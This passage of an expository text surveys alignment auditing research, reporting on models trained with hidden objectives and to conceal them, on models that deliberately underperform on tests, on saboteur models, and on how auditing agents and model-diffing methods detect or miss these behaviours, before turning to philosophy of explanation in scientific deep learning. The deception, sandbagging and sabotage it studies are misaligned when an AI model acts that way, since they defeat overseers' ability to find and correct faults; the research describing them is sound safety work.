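A developer can check the behaviours an audit finds, but she can't count the ones it missed. For example, she can count how often a chatbot answers English questions in Russian, as an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did. But an audit's detection rate is the share of all the behaviours there are to find that it actually finds, and nobody knows that total for an ordinary model. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own evaluation in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They can measure how well a reported difference between two models holds up on new prompts, but not how many real differences went unreported.

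Researchers therefore fine-tune a model to show a chosen behaviour and don't tell the searchers what it is. The secrecy is essential because confirming a suggested behaviour is much easier than thinking of it. It also means a team of people can attempt each exercise only once, as Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams of researchers a language model with a hidden objective. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers. Marks and colleagues taught their model 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model's hidden objective was to give the answers that would score highly if these claims were true, and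 the researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that even tens of researcher-hours did not guarantee success.

Four results are too few to show which tools mattered. Anthropic later gave the same task to an agent, a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools, because researchers can rerun an agent as often as they like. The agent could chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning, and read its internal representations. It found the objective in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to settle on an early hypothesis, and running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training data search were key to finding the objective.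 Both rates may be unrepresentative, since Anthropic had also used this exercise to develop the agent. An outside auditor usually wouldn't have the training data.

Other exercises have gone worse. In one described by Kocher and colleagues, auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors had to identify the underperforming models and the affected tests, and they classified only one of the five models correctly.

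### AuditBench

A tool that helps to find one planted objective may not help to find another. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours, each in four versions of the same 70-billion-parameter language model, for a total of 56 models. The behaviours include agreeing with users who are wrong, slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and presenting code that works only on the given test cases as a complete solution.

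The four versions differ in their training. Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations in which an assistant displayed it, and half from 40,000 documents describing an assistant that had it. All of them had further training, in a weaker or a stronger form, not to admit to the behaviour.

The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 set-ups it could chat with the model, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them described it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every set-up 16 times on every model.

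Three of the tools change how the agent gets text from the model. In text completion, the model continues a passage with no chat format. In user simulation, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the model's answer. Each tool came in a plain version, where the agent wrote the prompts, and an assisted version, where a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results at once.

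| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User simulation, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, plain | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, as in the Othello experiments. The other four tools also worked on activations. Activation oracles and a second kind of steering each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

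### Why varied prompts did best

The plain and assisted tools give access to the same information, so the gap of around 20 points must come from how the agent used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words the model would probably have said anyway. With the assisted versions, the agent didn't have to decide whether to try a completion or which words to prefill.

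Variety matters most when a behaviour depends on the situation. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. An agent chatting with this model has no reason to claim that it works at Anthropic, but in user simulation the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With the weaker kind of training against disclosure, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

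Success rates differed widely between types of model, which the overall averages don't show. Assisted text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a passage resembles what those models did in training. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who doesn't know how her model might have learned a behaviour can't tell which of these rates to expect.

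An extra tool can hurt the agent's results by distracting it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions as it did with chat alone. It identified the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but identified a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

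The agent also failed to use good evidence. For the model that wrote code to fit the test cases, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, so the ranking of the tools could change with a stronger one.

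This kind of test also requires that the model actually shows the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 of their models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did. They also released versions built on a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of these with prompts meant to trigger the behaviour. Only seven showed it more than 50% of the time and clearly more often than the original model. If a model hardly ever shows its planted behaviour, an audit's failure to find it is little evidence of how well the auditing tool works.

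### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who still has the model from before fine-tuning can search for what changed. She runs the same text through both models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for each of the first five tokens of 10,000 texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averaged the results:

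δⱼ = E[ h_after,ⱼ − h_before,ⱼ ],

where h is the activation in a middle layer at token j, and E is the average over texts.

Suppose that at the third token of a text about the weather, the activation is (2, 1) before fine-tuning and (2.5, 1.1) after. At the same position in a text about football, it goes from (−1, 4) to (−0.5, 3.9). The differences are (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.1), and their average is (0.5, 0). Subtracting removes most of what the texts are about, and averaging removes changes peculiar to one text, which leaves the change that fine-tuning made in both.

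Minder and colleagues interpreted this remainder in two ways. They inserted it into a short prompt and checked which tokens the model then predicted, and they added it to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests. One of their models had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. For this model, the first method returned tokens such as "cat" and "kitty", and the second made the model mention cats in a joke about a barista and a physicist.

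They then gave these readings to an agent and asked it what the fine-tuning had been about. An agent that had the readings and could ask five questions named the broad subject for 91% of the 33 models. The best agent without the readings named it for 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. Details were harder to identify, and only 30% of the descriptions from the agent with the readings scored at least 4 out of 5, compared with 1% from the agent without them.

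The traces may be this clear only because the fine-tuning data were uniform. If every example concerns baking, the model can lower its error by favouring baking whatever the input. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average score no longer rose above 2, the mark for naming the broad subject. The varied training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no readable traces.

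Kocher and colleagues compare outputs instead, so they don't need the activations. For each possible next token v after a text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = ℓ_after(v, x) − ℓ_before(v, x),

where ℓ is the score a model gives to the token before it turns its scores into probabilities. At each position they note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and then count which tokens appear most often in these lists. A thousand texts with 30 positions each are usually enough. This found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text they tried.

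Kocher and colleagues applied the method to a public replication of the model with the 52 false claims. The most frequent tokens included several forms of "AI", followed by "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate", and the list related to at least a third of the claims. A token gives only the subject of a claim. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" knows to ask about Kotlin, but she still has to discover the false claim the model learned, that reward models penalise one feature of the language. The researchers also had the list of claims when they looked for matches, and a general token such as "math" is easy to match to something. The choice of texts also mattered, since they found a claim about colour words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

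An auditor who can see only finished answers can have a language model describe how two models' answers to each prompt differ, group similar descriptions, and test each group on new prompts. Kempf and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts from real users and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, a change Google had not documented. In a second experiment, the researchers used a model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods they tried missed the assumption, and when they checked the answers afterwards, they found that none had expressed it in words.

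Methods for comparing models are hard to rank by their scores because the scores measure different things. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) subtracts one model's weights from the other's and flags unusual inputs. It reports the share of relevant inputs flagged, while Minder and colleagues grade a description of the whole model. It can also be hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused a difference when the data change along with the model. For sparse autoencoders, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a remedy in which researchers retrain the autoencoder with only the data changed, then with only the model changed, and then with both changed. Features that appear only when both change probably come from the fine-tuning.

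### From planted behaviour to ordinary models

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones a model picks up in ordinary training, because training on a narrow set of examples leaves strong traces. They may also be harder to find, because every model in AuditBench was trained not to disclose its planted behaviour, whereas nobody trained the newer Gemini model to hide its tables. Neither consideration is enough to calculate one detection rate from the other.

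The rate also depends on who is searching. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues gave an auditor at Anthropic five versions of a Claude model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Three had learned to sabotage the company's work but had not been trained to conceal it, and two were harmless. An auditing program first held about 2,100 test conversations, and the auditor then had two hours to examine the results. He identified all five correctly. The program's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but those conversations were lost among thousands of others, many of which contained unrelated odd behaviour.

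Finding three out of three is encouraging but doesn't establish a high detection rate. An audit that detects such models only 37% of the time would still catch three in a row about once in 20 attempts. Including harmless models was useful because an auditor who accuses every model also has a perfect detection rate. AuditBench can't measure false alarms, since all its models have something to find.

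### What follows from an empty search

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that her model has a certain kind of unwanted behaviour, and that her audit would find it 60% of the time. Of 100 models in this position, 30 have the behaviour. The audit finds it in 18 of them and misses it in 12. It also finds nothing in the 70 models without the behaviour, if we ignore false alarms. So 82 audits come back empty, and in 12 of those cases the behaviour is present:

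P(present | nothing found) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.82 ≈ 15%.

The empty search has halved her estimate, and how far it falls depends on the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Probability that the behaviour is present after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 22% | 25% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 87% | 5% |

The 22% rate is close to AuditBench's average for the hardest type of model, and the 87% rate is close to its best result for the easiest. A developer who doesn't know which type she has can only put the remaining probability between 5% and 25%, and that range assumes the benchmark resembles her own case. If she has no idea of the detection rate, she has almost no reason to lower her estimate from 30% after a search that finds nothing.

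She could search again. If the second audit also has a 60% chance of finding the behaviour, regardless of the first result, two empty searches bring the probability down to about 6%. But repeated audits tend to miss the same behaviours. With chat alone, AuditBench's agent identified the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 17. In the extreme case, an audit has a rate of 60% because it always finds six out of ten kinds of behaviour and never finds the other four. Repeating that audit any number of times would leave the probability at 15%, so she would do better to spend the time on a different tool or set of prompts.

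## Turning a learned pattern into knowledge about the world

Probes, interventions and audits can show which patterns a model uses, but a scientist usually also wants to know why those patterns occur. For example, someone would have to study the hospitals to learn why one recorded pneumonia so much more often than the other, because inspecting the pneumonia detectors' weights could not explain the difference.

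In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart writes out a network's prediction as an argument to show what is missing. In 2021, Weyn and colleagues trained networks to forecast the weather from recent readings, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Each forecast amounts to an argument: today's temperatures and pressures have certain values; tomorrow's values depend on today's in the way the network calculates; therefore, tomorrow's values will be such and such. A conventional simulation has the same form, but its programmers built in the equations of fluid motion, which are laws of nature that also explain many other things. The network's second premise may also break down into statements about laws or causes, but someone who has only trained the network can't tell whether it does. She may believe that it contains an explanation without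 knowing what the explanation is. But on Beisbart's account, she understands only if she has good reason to accept a correct explanation and can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened if the pressure had been lower.

Researchers have extracted a law from a network, but they had built much of the law into the network. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a network on observed orbits in the solar system and used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart points out that they had designed the network's connections to represent forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Vafa and colleagues trained their orbit transformer without this design or these assumptions, and symbolic regression failed to recover the law from it.

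### Boge's three steps

Boge, who introduced the term what-opacity, also described how scientists can go from a network's success to understanding the mechanism behind the data.

1. Before training, they conceptualise the inputs and outputs, which means deciding what the numbers stand for.
2. After training, they establish what the model represents, given those meanings.
3. They use background knowledge to connect what the model represents to a mechanism.

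The exclusive-or network shows why we need to know what the inputs and outputs stand for before we can explain the pattern. The same nine parameters could describe two statements of which exactly one is true, or two switches that control a lamp. Only someone who knows that the inputs are switches can explain the output in terms of wires and currents.

Particle physicists rely heavily on theory at each step. They use it to interpret electrical signals from a detector as the energies and paths of particles. Before training a network, they already have a description of the particle they are looking for, and they label simulated collisions as signal or background. These labels let them use the trained network's output to estimate how much better a hypothesis about a new particle fits the data than the background alone does. If real data contain more signal-like collisions than the background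 should produce, they can infer that the particle exists.

### Discoveries without concepts

Boge argues that this chain can break when a network learns without labels. Physicists can train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild records of particle collisions, then look for collisions that it rebuilds badly. In tests on simulated data, Farina and colleagues found that such a network could pick out unusual collisions even if its training data included some, as long as there were not too many. Such a network might flag traces of a particle that no theory predicts.

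The physicists would then know that certain collisions were unusual, but not necessarily why. They could adjust an existing theory until it produced such collisions, or check whether they had misunderstood the ordinary background. Boge is concerned with the case where neither works. This is most likely when scientists are exploring without a theory to guide them, an unsupervised network finds something unexpected, and explaining it requires radically new concepts. Such concepts can take a long time to develop. Michael Faraday, for example, needed about two decades to work out his idea of lines of magnetic force.

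Scientists made discoveries they could not explain long before they had neural networks. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, surprised physicists when they found it in the twentieth century. But they could describe it as a particle with a certain charge and mass, whereas a network might give them only a list of unusual collisions.

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) calls his earlier account too specific about the conditions. He describes a broader problem that can also arise with labelled data. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from his trainer, and researchers use the horse's name for networks that rely on shortcuts. One network got very high scores at a pinball video game without using the flippers, by repeatedly nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over the same switch.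 On a real table, this would probably have ended the game. An Actually Smart Hans would instead rely on a feature that holds across the data and helps with prediction, but for which people have no concept.

Boge argues that networks develop functional proxies, parts that function as a concept would in a limited range of tasks, rather than concepts in the full sense. His clearest example is SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict the motion of a pendulum. It had to compress the pendulum's past positions into three units before making a prediction. One unit tracked how strongly the motion was damped, another the spring constant (the strength of the force pulling the pendulum back), and the last was barely active. The researchers could see this because they already knew both constants and could plot each unit against them, but they would not have known what to plot for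 a system that nobody understood.

A researcher with an accurate network may not be able to tell whether it is a Clever Hans, which relies on a shortcut, or an Actually Smart Hans, which has learned something real about the world. She can test it on data from other sources, where a shortcut is more likely to fail. Even if the network passes, she still won't know what feature it is using.

### Evidence that links a model to its target

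Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, thinks that opacity is usually not the main obstacle. She begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which two kinds of coin lie on a board and any coin with fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours moves to the nearest free space. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model explains how mild individual preferences could segregate a city without institutional racism. It could not explain why any actual city was segregated until researchers studied why people move, and by the early 1990s they had limited evidence that such preferences play a part. Knowing how a programmer coded the model, or which way each coin moved, would not have helped explain segregation in actual cities.

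Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target link uncertainty. She compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | Task | Evidence linking the model to its target |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | Recognise skin cancer in photographs | Strong, since doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Deep Patient | Predict 78 medical conditions from hospital records | Partial |
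| Face classifier | Predict sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very weak for the causes its developers proposed |

Deep Patient, a model trained on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested on 76,214, increased predictive accuracy by 15%. But it did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected that doctors screen for diabetes so routinely that having had the test reveals little about a patient. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The model can show that records contain enough information to predict a disease and suggest correlations for clinical studies to investigate, but it can't yet explain why a patient becomes ill.

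The face classifier had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when given five photographs of each person. Its developers presented this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But the classifier also used grooming and poses in dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan also cites other research that counts against the theory. The classifier's accuracy therefore does little to support the theory.

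This account convincingly explains why three similar networks differ in what they can explain, but it depends on knowing something about what each network uses. Evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer is relevant only to a classifier that uses that appearance. More dermatological evidence would not have helped anyone understand cancer through the predictions of the classifier that relied on ink marks. Sullivan partly allows for this by excluding models about which people know only the inputs and outputs, and by relying on saliency maps to catch obvious substitutes for the intended feature. But the randomisation tests showed that such maps can look convincing without depending on what a network has learned. Her argument works better against the importance of how-opacity, because a doctor does not need to know how gradient descent arrived at the weights, though she does need to know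 which pattern requires evidence.

### Discovery and justification

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede relies on an old distinction between how scientists arrive at a claim and how they justify it. Duede argues that a network's opacity matters when scientists present its output as the finding, but not when they use the output only to decide where to look and then justify the resulting claim by other means.

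One of Duede's examples is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. The best existing theory had an AUC of 0.583. In 2018, DeVries and colleagues trained a network that reached 0.85, and its predictions were largely uncorrelated with the theory's. They then compared the network's map of likely aftershocks with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities describing the stress in the ground, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede argues that a theory using these quantities can be tested like any other, whether or not the network represents them.

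A year later, Mignan and Broccardo matched the network's AUC of 0.85 using a logistic regression with two parameters, where the network had more than 13,000. This fits Duede's view that the justification does not depend on the network. It also means the network's success was not evidence that the task needed a complicated pattern.

All four philosophers agree that accurate prediction is not explanation, but they disagree about what the network contributes. Sullivan argues that the model itself helps to explain the phenomenon once there is enough evidence linking the model to the phenomenon. Duede argues that scientists can leave the model out once they have justified the claim it suggested. Beisbart accepts that networks are useful for discovery, but denies that they typically provide an explanation in themselves, because scientists usually don't know whether a network contains one.

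Boge and Duede disagree about an earlier stage. Duede's account helps only once somebody has a hypothesis to test, and Boge doubts that people will always be able to form one. How often they can is an empirical question, so we should look at what happened when researchers tried.

### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under such deformations. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, while others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were related but did not know how.

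Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. As Duede reports, it was right for about 78% of held-out knots, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured the importance of each input by

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the network's error on one knot, xᵢ is the input, and the average runs over all the training examples. Three inputs stood out, namely the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, and a number λ. These describe the size and shape of a tube around the knot, with μ measuring the way around the tube and λ the way along it.

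The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. If λ is 12 and μ is 0.6 + 0.8i, then λ/μ is 7.2 − 9.6i and the slope is 7.2. They conjectured that twice the signature σ is always close to the slope, with a gap limited by the volume:

|2σ − slope| < c₁·vol + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. A signature of 4 would leave a gap of 0.8 in this example. But when the mathematicians deliberately constructed unusual knots, they found some that broke the rule. They corrected the conjecture and proved that

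|2σ − slope| ≤ c·vol·inj⁻³,

where c is a constant and inj, the injectivity radius, is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. Halving inj makes the permitted gap eight times as large.

As Duede says, the proof is valid no matter how the mathematicians came to suspect the result. Sullivan's account leaves open what, other than empirical evidence, could link a model to a mathematical fact, and the proof provides such a link. Duede considers the objection that the attribution step made the network less opaque. He replies that the inputs were never opaque, and that the researchers could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. With 20 inputs, for example, there are only 1,140 sets of three.

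That reply is sound, but it also shows how favourable this case was. Mathematicians had already defined every input, so the first of Boge's steps was complete before training began. They needed a new concept, the slope, but could build it from two quantities they already had. A network trained on pictures of knots might have reached the same accuracy, but an attribution map would have highlighted pixels rather than mathematical quantities.

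### Chess concepts taught by example

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, looked for ideas in its activations that strong players might not have. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores several lines of play and rejects most of them. The researchers looked for directions v such that

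v·h⁺ > v·h⁻,

where h⁺ is an activation from the line AlphaZero preferred and h⁻ is one from a line it rejected. Such a direction is a candidate for a concept that influences the choice.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" kept a candidate pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on positions that exemplify it, chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. It also discarded candidates that activations from human games could reproduce about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games, since people might already know those patterns.

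Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's choices, and solved new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. The sample was very small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of puzzle.

The experiment is still some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the Actually Smart Hans problem. Boge expects that a network could not sensibly communicate what it had found, because its proxies lack a human concept's connections to other ideas. But the grandmasters seem to have learned something from examples, without an explanation in words from AlphaZero. What they learned may be closer to a skill than an explanation, since a player can find a move without being able to explain why it works. Chess also avoids most of the difficulty that concerns Sullivan. The rules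 fully define the world that AlphaZero's knowledge is about, so nobody has to ask whether the training positions resemble real chess.

### Sex differences in the retina

Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients and tested them on two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors had not known that such photographs revealed it. The study's attribution maps for sex highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula (the centre of the retina), which include most of the structures a doctor would name.

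This comes close to an Actually Smart Hans, because the pattern is real enough to transfer to new patients and nobody had a description of it. It is also a hard case for Sullivan's approach. The predictions were undoubtedly right, but researchers could not collect evidence about the cause until they had some idea of which feature to study. In 2021, Korot and colleagues found that a similar network was less accurate for patients with disease at the centre of the retina. This suggests that the region matters, but it doesn't identify which feature there the network uses.

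Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, went further by forming hypotheses and testing them on separate sets of photographs. They trained a network to recognise sex, studied its attribution maps, and listed 14 ways in which men's and women's eyes might differ. They measured these differences directly in a second set of photographs, where nine were statistically significant, and tested those nine in a third set, where five held up. In men's eyes, the network of blood vessels was longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

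The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a photograph. After the training, they did significantly better.

The study supports Duede's view, since the five differences rest on measurements of eyes and would stand even if the attribution maps were misleading. It also weakens Boge's worry for this case, because people could describe at least part of the pattern with concepts they already had, such as length and darkness. But nine of the 14 suggestions failed at one of the two stages, so the maps were a source of guesses that needed checking. A real difference between men's and women's eyes may also not be one the network uses. To find out whether it is, the researchers would have to alter the vessels in a photograph and see whether the prediction changed. The photographs alone can't explain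 why the vessels differ, which is a separate question for biologists.

### Missing labels in protein databases

Biologists have begun to apply similar methods to protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Simon and Zou (2025), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of one such model, ESM-2. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the site where a protein binds another molecule, and these features covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the model's individual units per layer clearly matched a concept, covering 15 concepts.

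A feature that closely matches a concept can also lead to a hypothesis. If it activates strongly on nearly every protein with a certain label, and equally strongly on one without it, the label may be missing from the database. One feature in ESM-2 responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It also activated strongly on a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry did not mention the pattern, and a second database, InterPro, supported the pattern's presence in that protein.

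This check was independent of the autoencoder. However, InterPro identifies such patterns largely by comparing sequences, and ESM-2 also learned from sequences, so both could be wrong about a protein for the same reason. Simon and Zou did not make the protein and test what it does in a laboratory. The hypothesis also used a concept that biologists already had. Many of the autoencoder's other features match no label in the databases. Some of these may correspond to biology that nobody has described, and others may be artefacts of the autoencoder. Comparing them with existing labels can't show which are which.

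## Predicting what will be learned from the architecture and training procedure

Probes, stress tests and audits all need a trained model. A developer about to use months of computing time would rather know beforehand which pattern her model will learn. She has already chosen the architecture, the error measure, the size of the starting weights and the step size. She can calculate the pattern from these choices in a few simple cases, and predict some of its general features in larger ones.

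### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learning method has to extend patterns beyond its training examples, and no way of doing this is best for every problem. David Wolpert published a precise version of this claim, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. With yes–no labels, all learning methods average 50% accuracy on unseen examples if every possible way of labelling the inputs counts equally.

In the coloured-objects example, the training data labels red circles 1 and blue squares 0, and includes no red squares or blue circles. There are four ways to label these two unseen objects. A learner that goes by colour predicts 1 for the red square and 0 for the blue circle. It gets both right under one labelling, one right under two others, and neither right under the last, so its average accuracy across the four is 50%. A learner that goes by shape has the same average, and so does one that always answers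 0.

The theorem counts all labellings equally, which is its weakness as a description of real problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, explain this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. For a random list of zeros and ones, the probability that some program at least k bits shorter than the list can produce it is at most 2^(1−k). With k = 20, that is about one in 500,000. Almost all possible labellings therefore have no pattern to learn. Real labels usually have one, and Goldblum and colleagues confirmed this by using trained networks to compress the labels of many datasets. They also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into small pictures and trained image networks on them. The networks learned rules that worked on new cases, although the pictures had no meaningful spatial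 layout.

The theorem still implies that the training examples alone can't determine what a model does with new inputs, so the rest must come from its inductive bias. Good results on new inputs mean that the bias suited the problem. Goldblum and colleagues find that language models favour sequences with short descriptions even when their weights are random, so some of this bias is present before training starts.

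A preference for short descriptions also leads to a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the learned function and n is the number of training examples. A function that needs 5,000 bits and fits 50,000 examples perfectly has an error of at most 19% on new data, with 95% confidence. But the guarantee depends only on the length of the program, and covers only new data from the same source. A rule that recognises a hospital's metal token in an X-ray could be shorter than one that recognises pneumonia, and would then get the better guarantee.

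### Two features that always agree

In the coloured-objects model, w₁·colour + w₂·shape, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount until they add up to 1. If they start at zero, they end at 0.5 each, which is the pair with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit. Colour and shape then each contribute half of the prediction for a red circle.

Now suppose that the engineer multiplies the second feature by 3, as she would if she recorded a length in feet instead of yards. A circle now has the value 3, and the weights fit when w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The slope for each weight is proportional to the value of its feature, so w₂ moves three times as fast as w₁. Starting from zero, the weights end at 0.1 and 0.3, again the smallest pair that fits. Colour now contributes 0.1 to the prediction and shape contributes 0.9, although only the unit of measurement has changed. She could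 have calculated these contributions before training.

The table also shows what happens from the two random starting points used earlier. The output for a red square is again w₁.

| Starting weights | Final weights, same scale | Output for red square | Final weights, shape × 3 | Output for red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 |
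| −0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2, 0.4 | −0.2 |

When the features have the same scale, even the smallest difference between the starting weights decides how the model classifies a red square. When the shape feature is three times larger, the model puts red squares in class 0 from every starting point where both weights lie between −0.3 and 0.3. The engineer can't predict the final weights without knowing the starting ones, but she can predict that the model will classify by shape.

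### A preference for simple functions

For a large network, nobody can list the functions that fit the data and calculate which one training will reach. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) came close in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* by choosing a very small problem. The network had to learn a yes–no answer for each of the 128 possible lists of seven zeros and ones. They trained it on 64 of these inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 answers but differ on the other 64 inputs, where a learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than chance.

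To measure the network's preferences before training, they gave it random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. The probability of getting a function f fell steeply with its complexity K(f), roughly as

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where a and b are constants.

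A preference this steep is necessary because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about a thousand times as many functions at 50 bits as at 40. If each 50-bit function is a thousand times less likely than each 40-bit function, the network is equally likely to produce a function from either group. If each is only 32 times less likely, the network is still 32 times more likely to produce a 50-bit function.

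Earlier researchers had seen the preference but couldn't easily change it, so some other property of the networks might have explained the networks' success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by using the tanh activation function and widening the spread of starting weights. On simple targets, networks with the weaker preference made many more errors on the other 64 inputs. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly. This is good evidence that the preference causes the success, at least in this setting.

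They then combined the preference with the training data. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random training examples, or about 0.1% for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. They multiplied this by the probability that the untrained network produces functions of each complexity to predict how complex the learned function would be. The prediction closely matched the results of a thousand training runs.

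But the runs reached many different functions, and the method predicted only their complexity. "Red means 1" and "round means 1" are about equally simple, so a preference for simplicity would not determine which one a network learns. The evidence also comes mainly from small networks in which every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer. On pictures of digits and everyday objects, networks with a weaker preference for simplicity again did worse, but the researchers couldn't calculate the full prediction there. They expect training to add other biases in large models such as GPT-4.

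### What a network learns first

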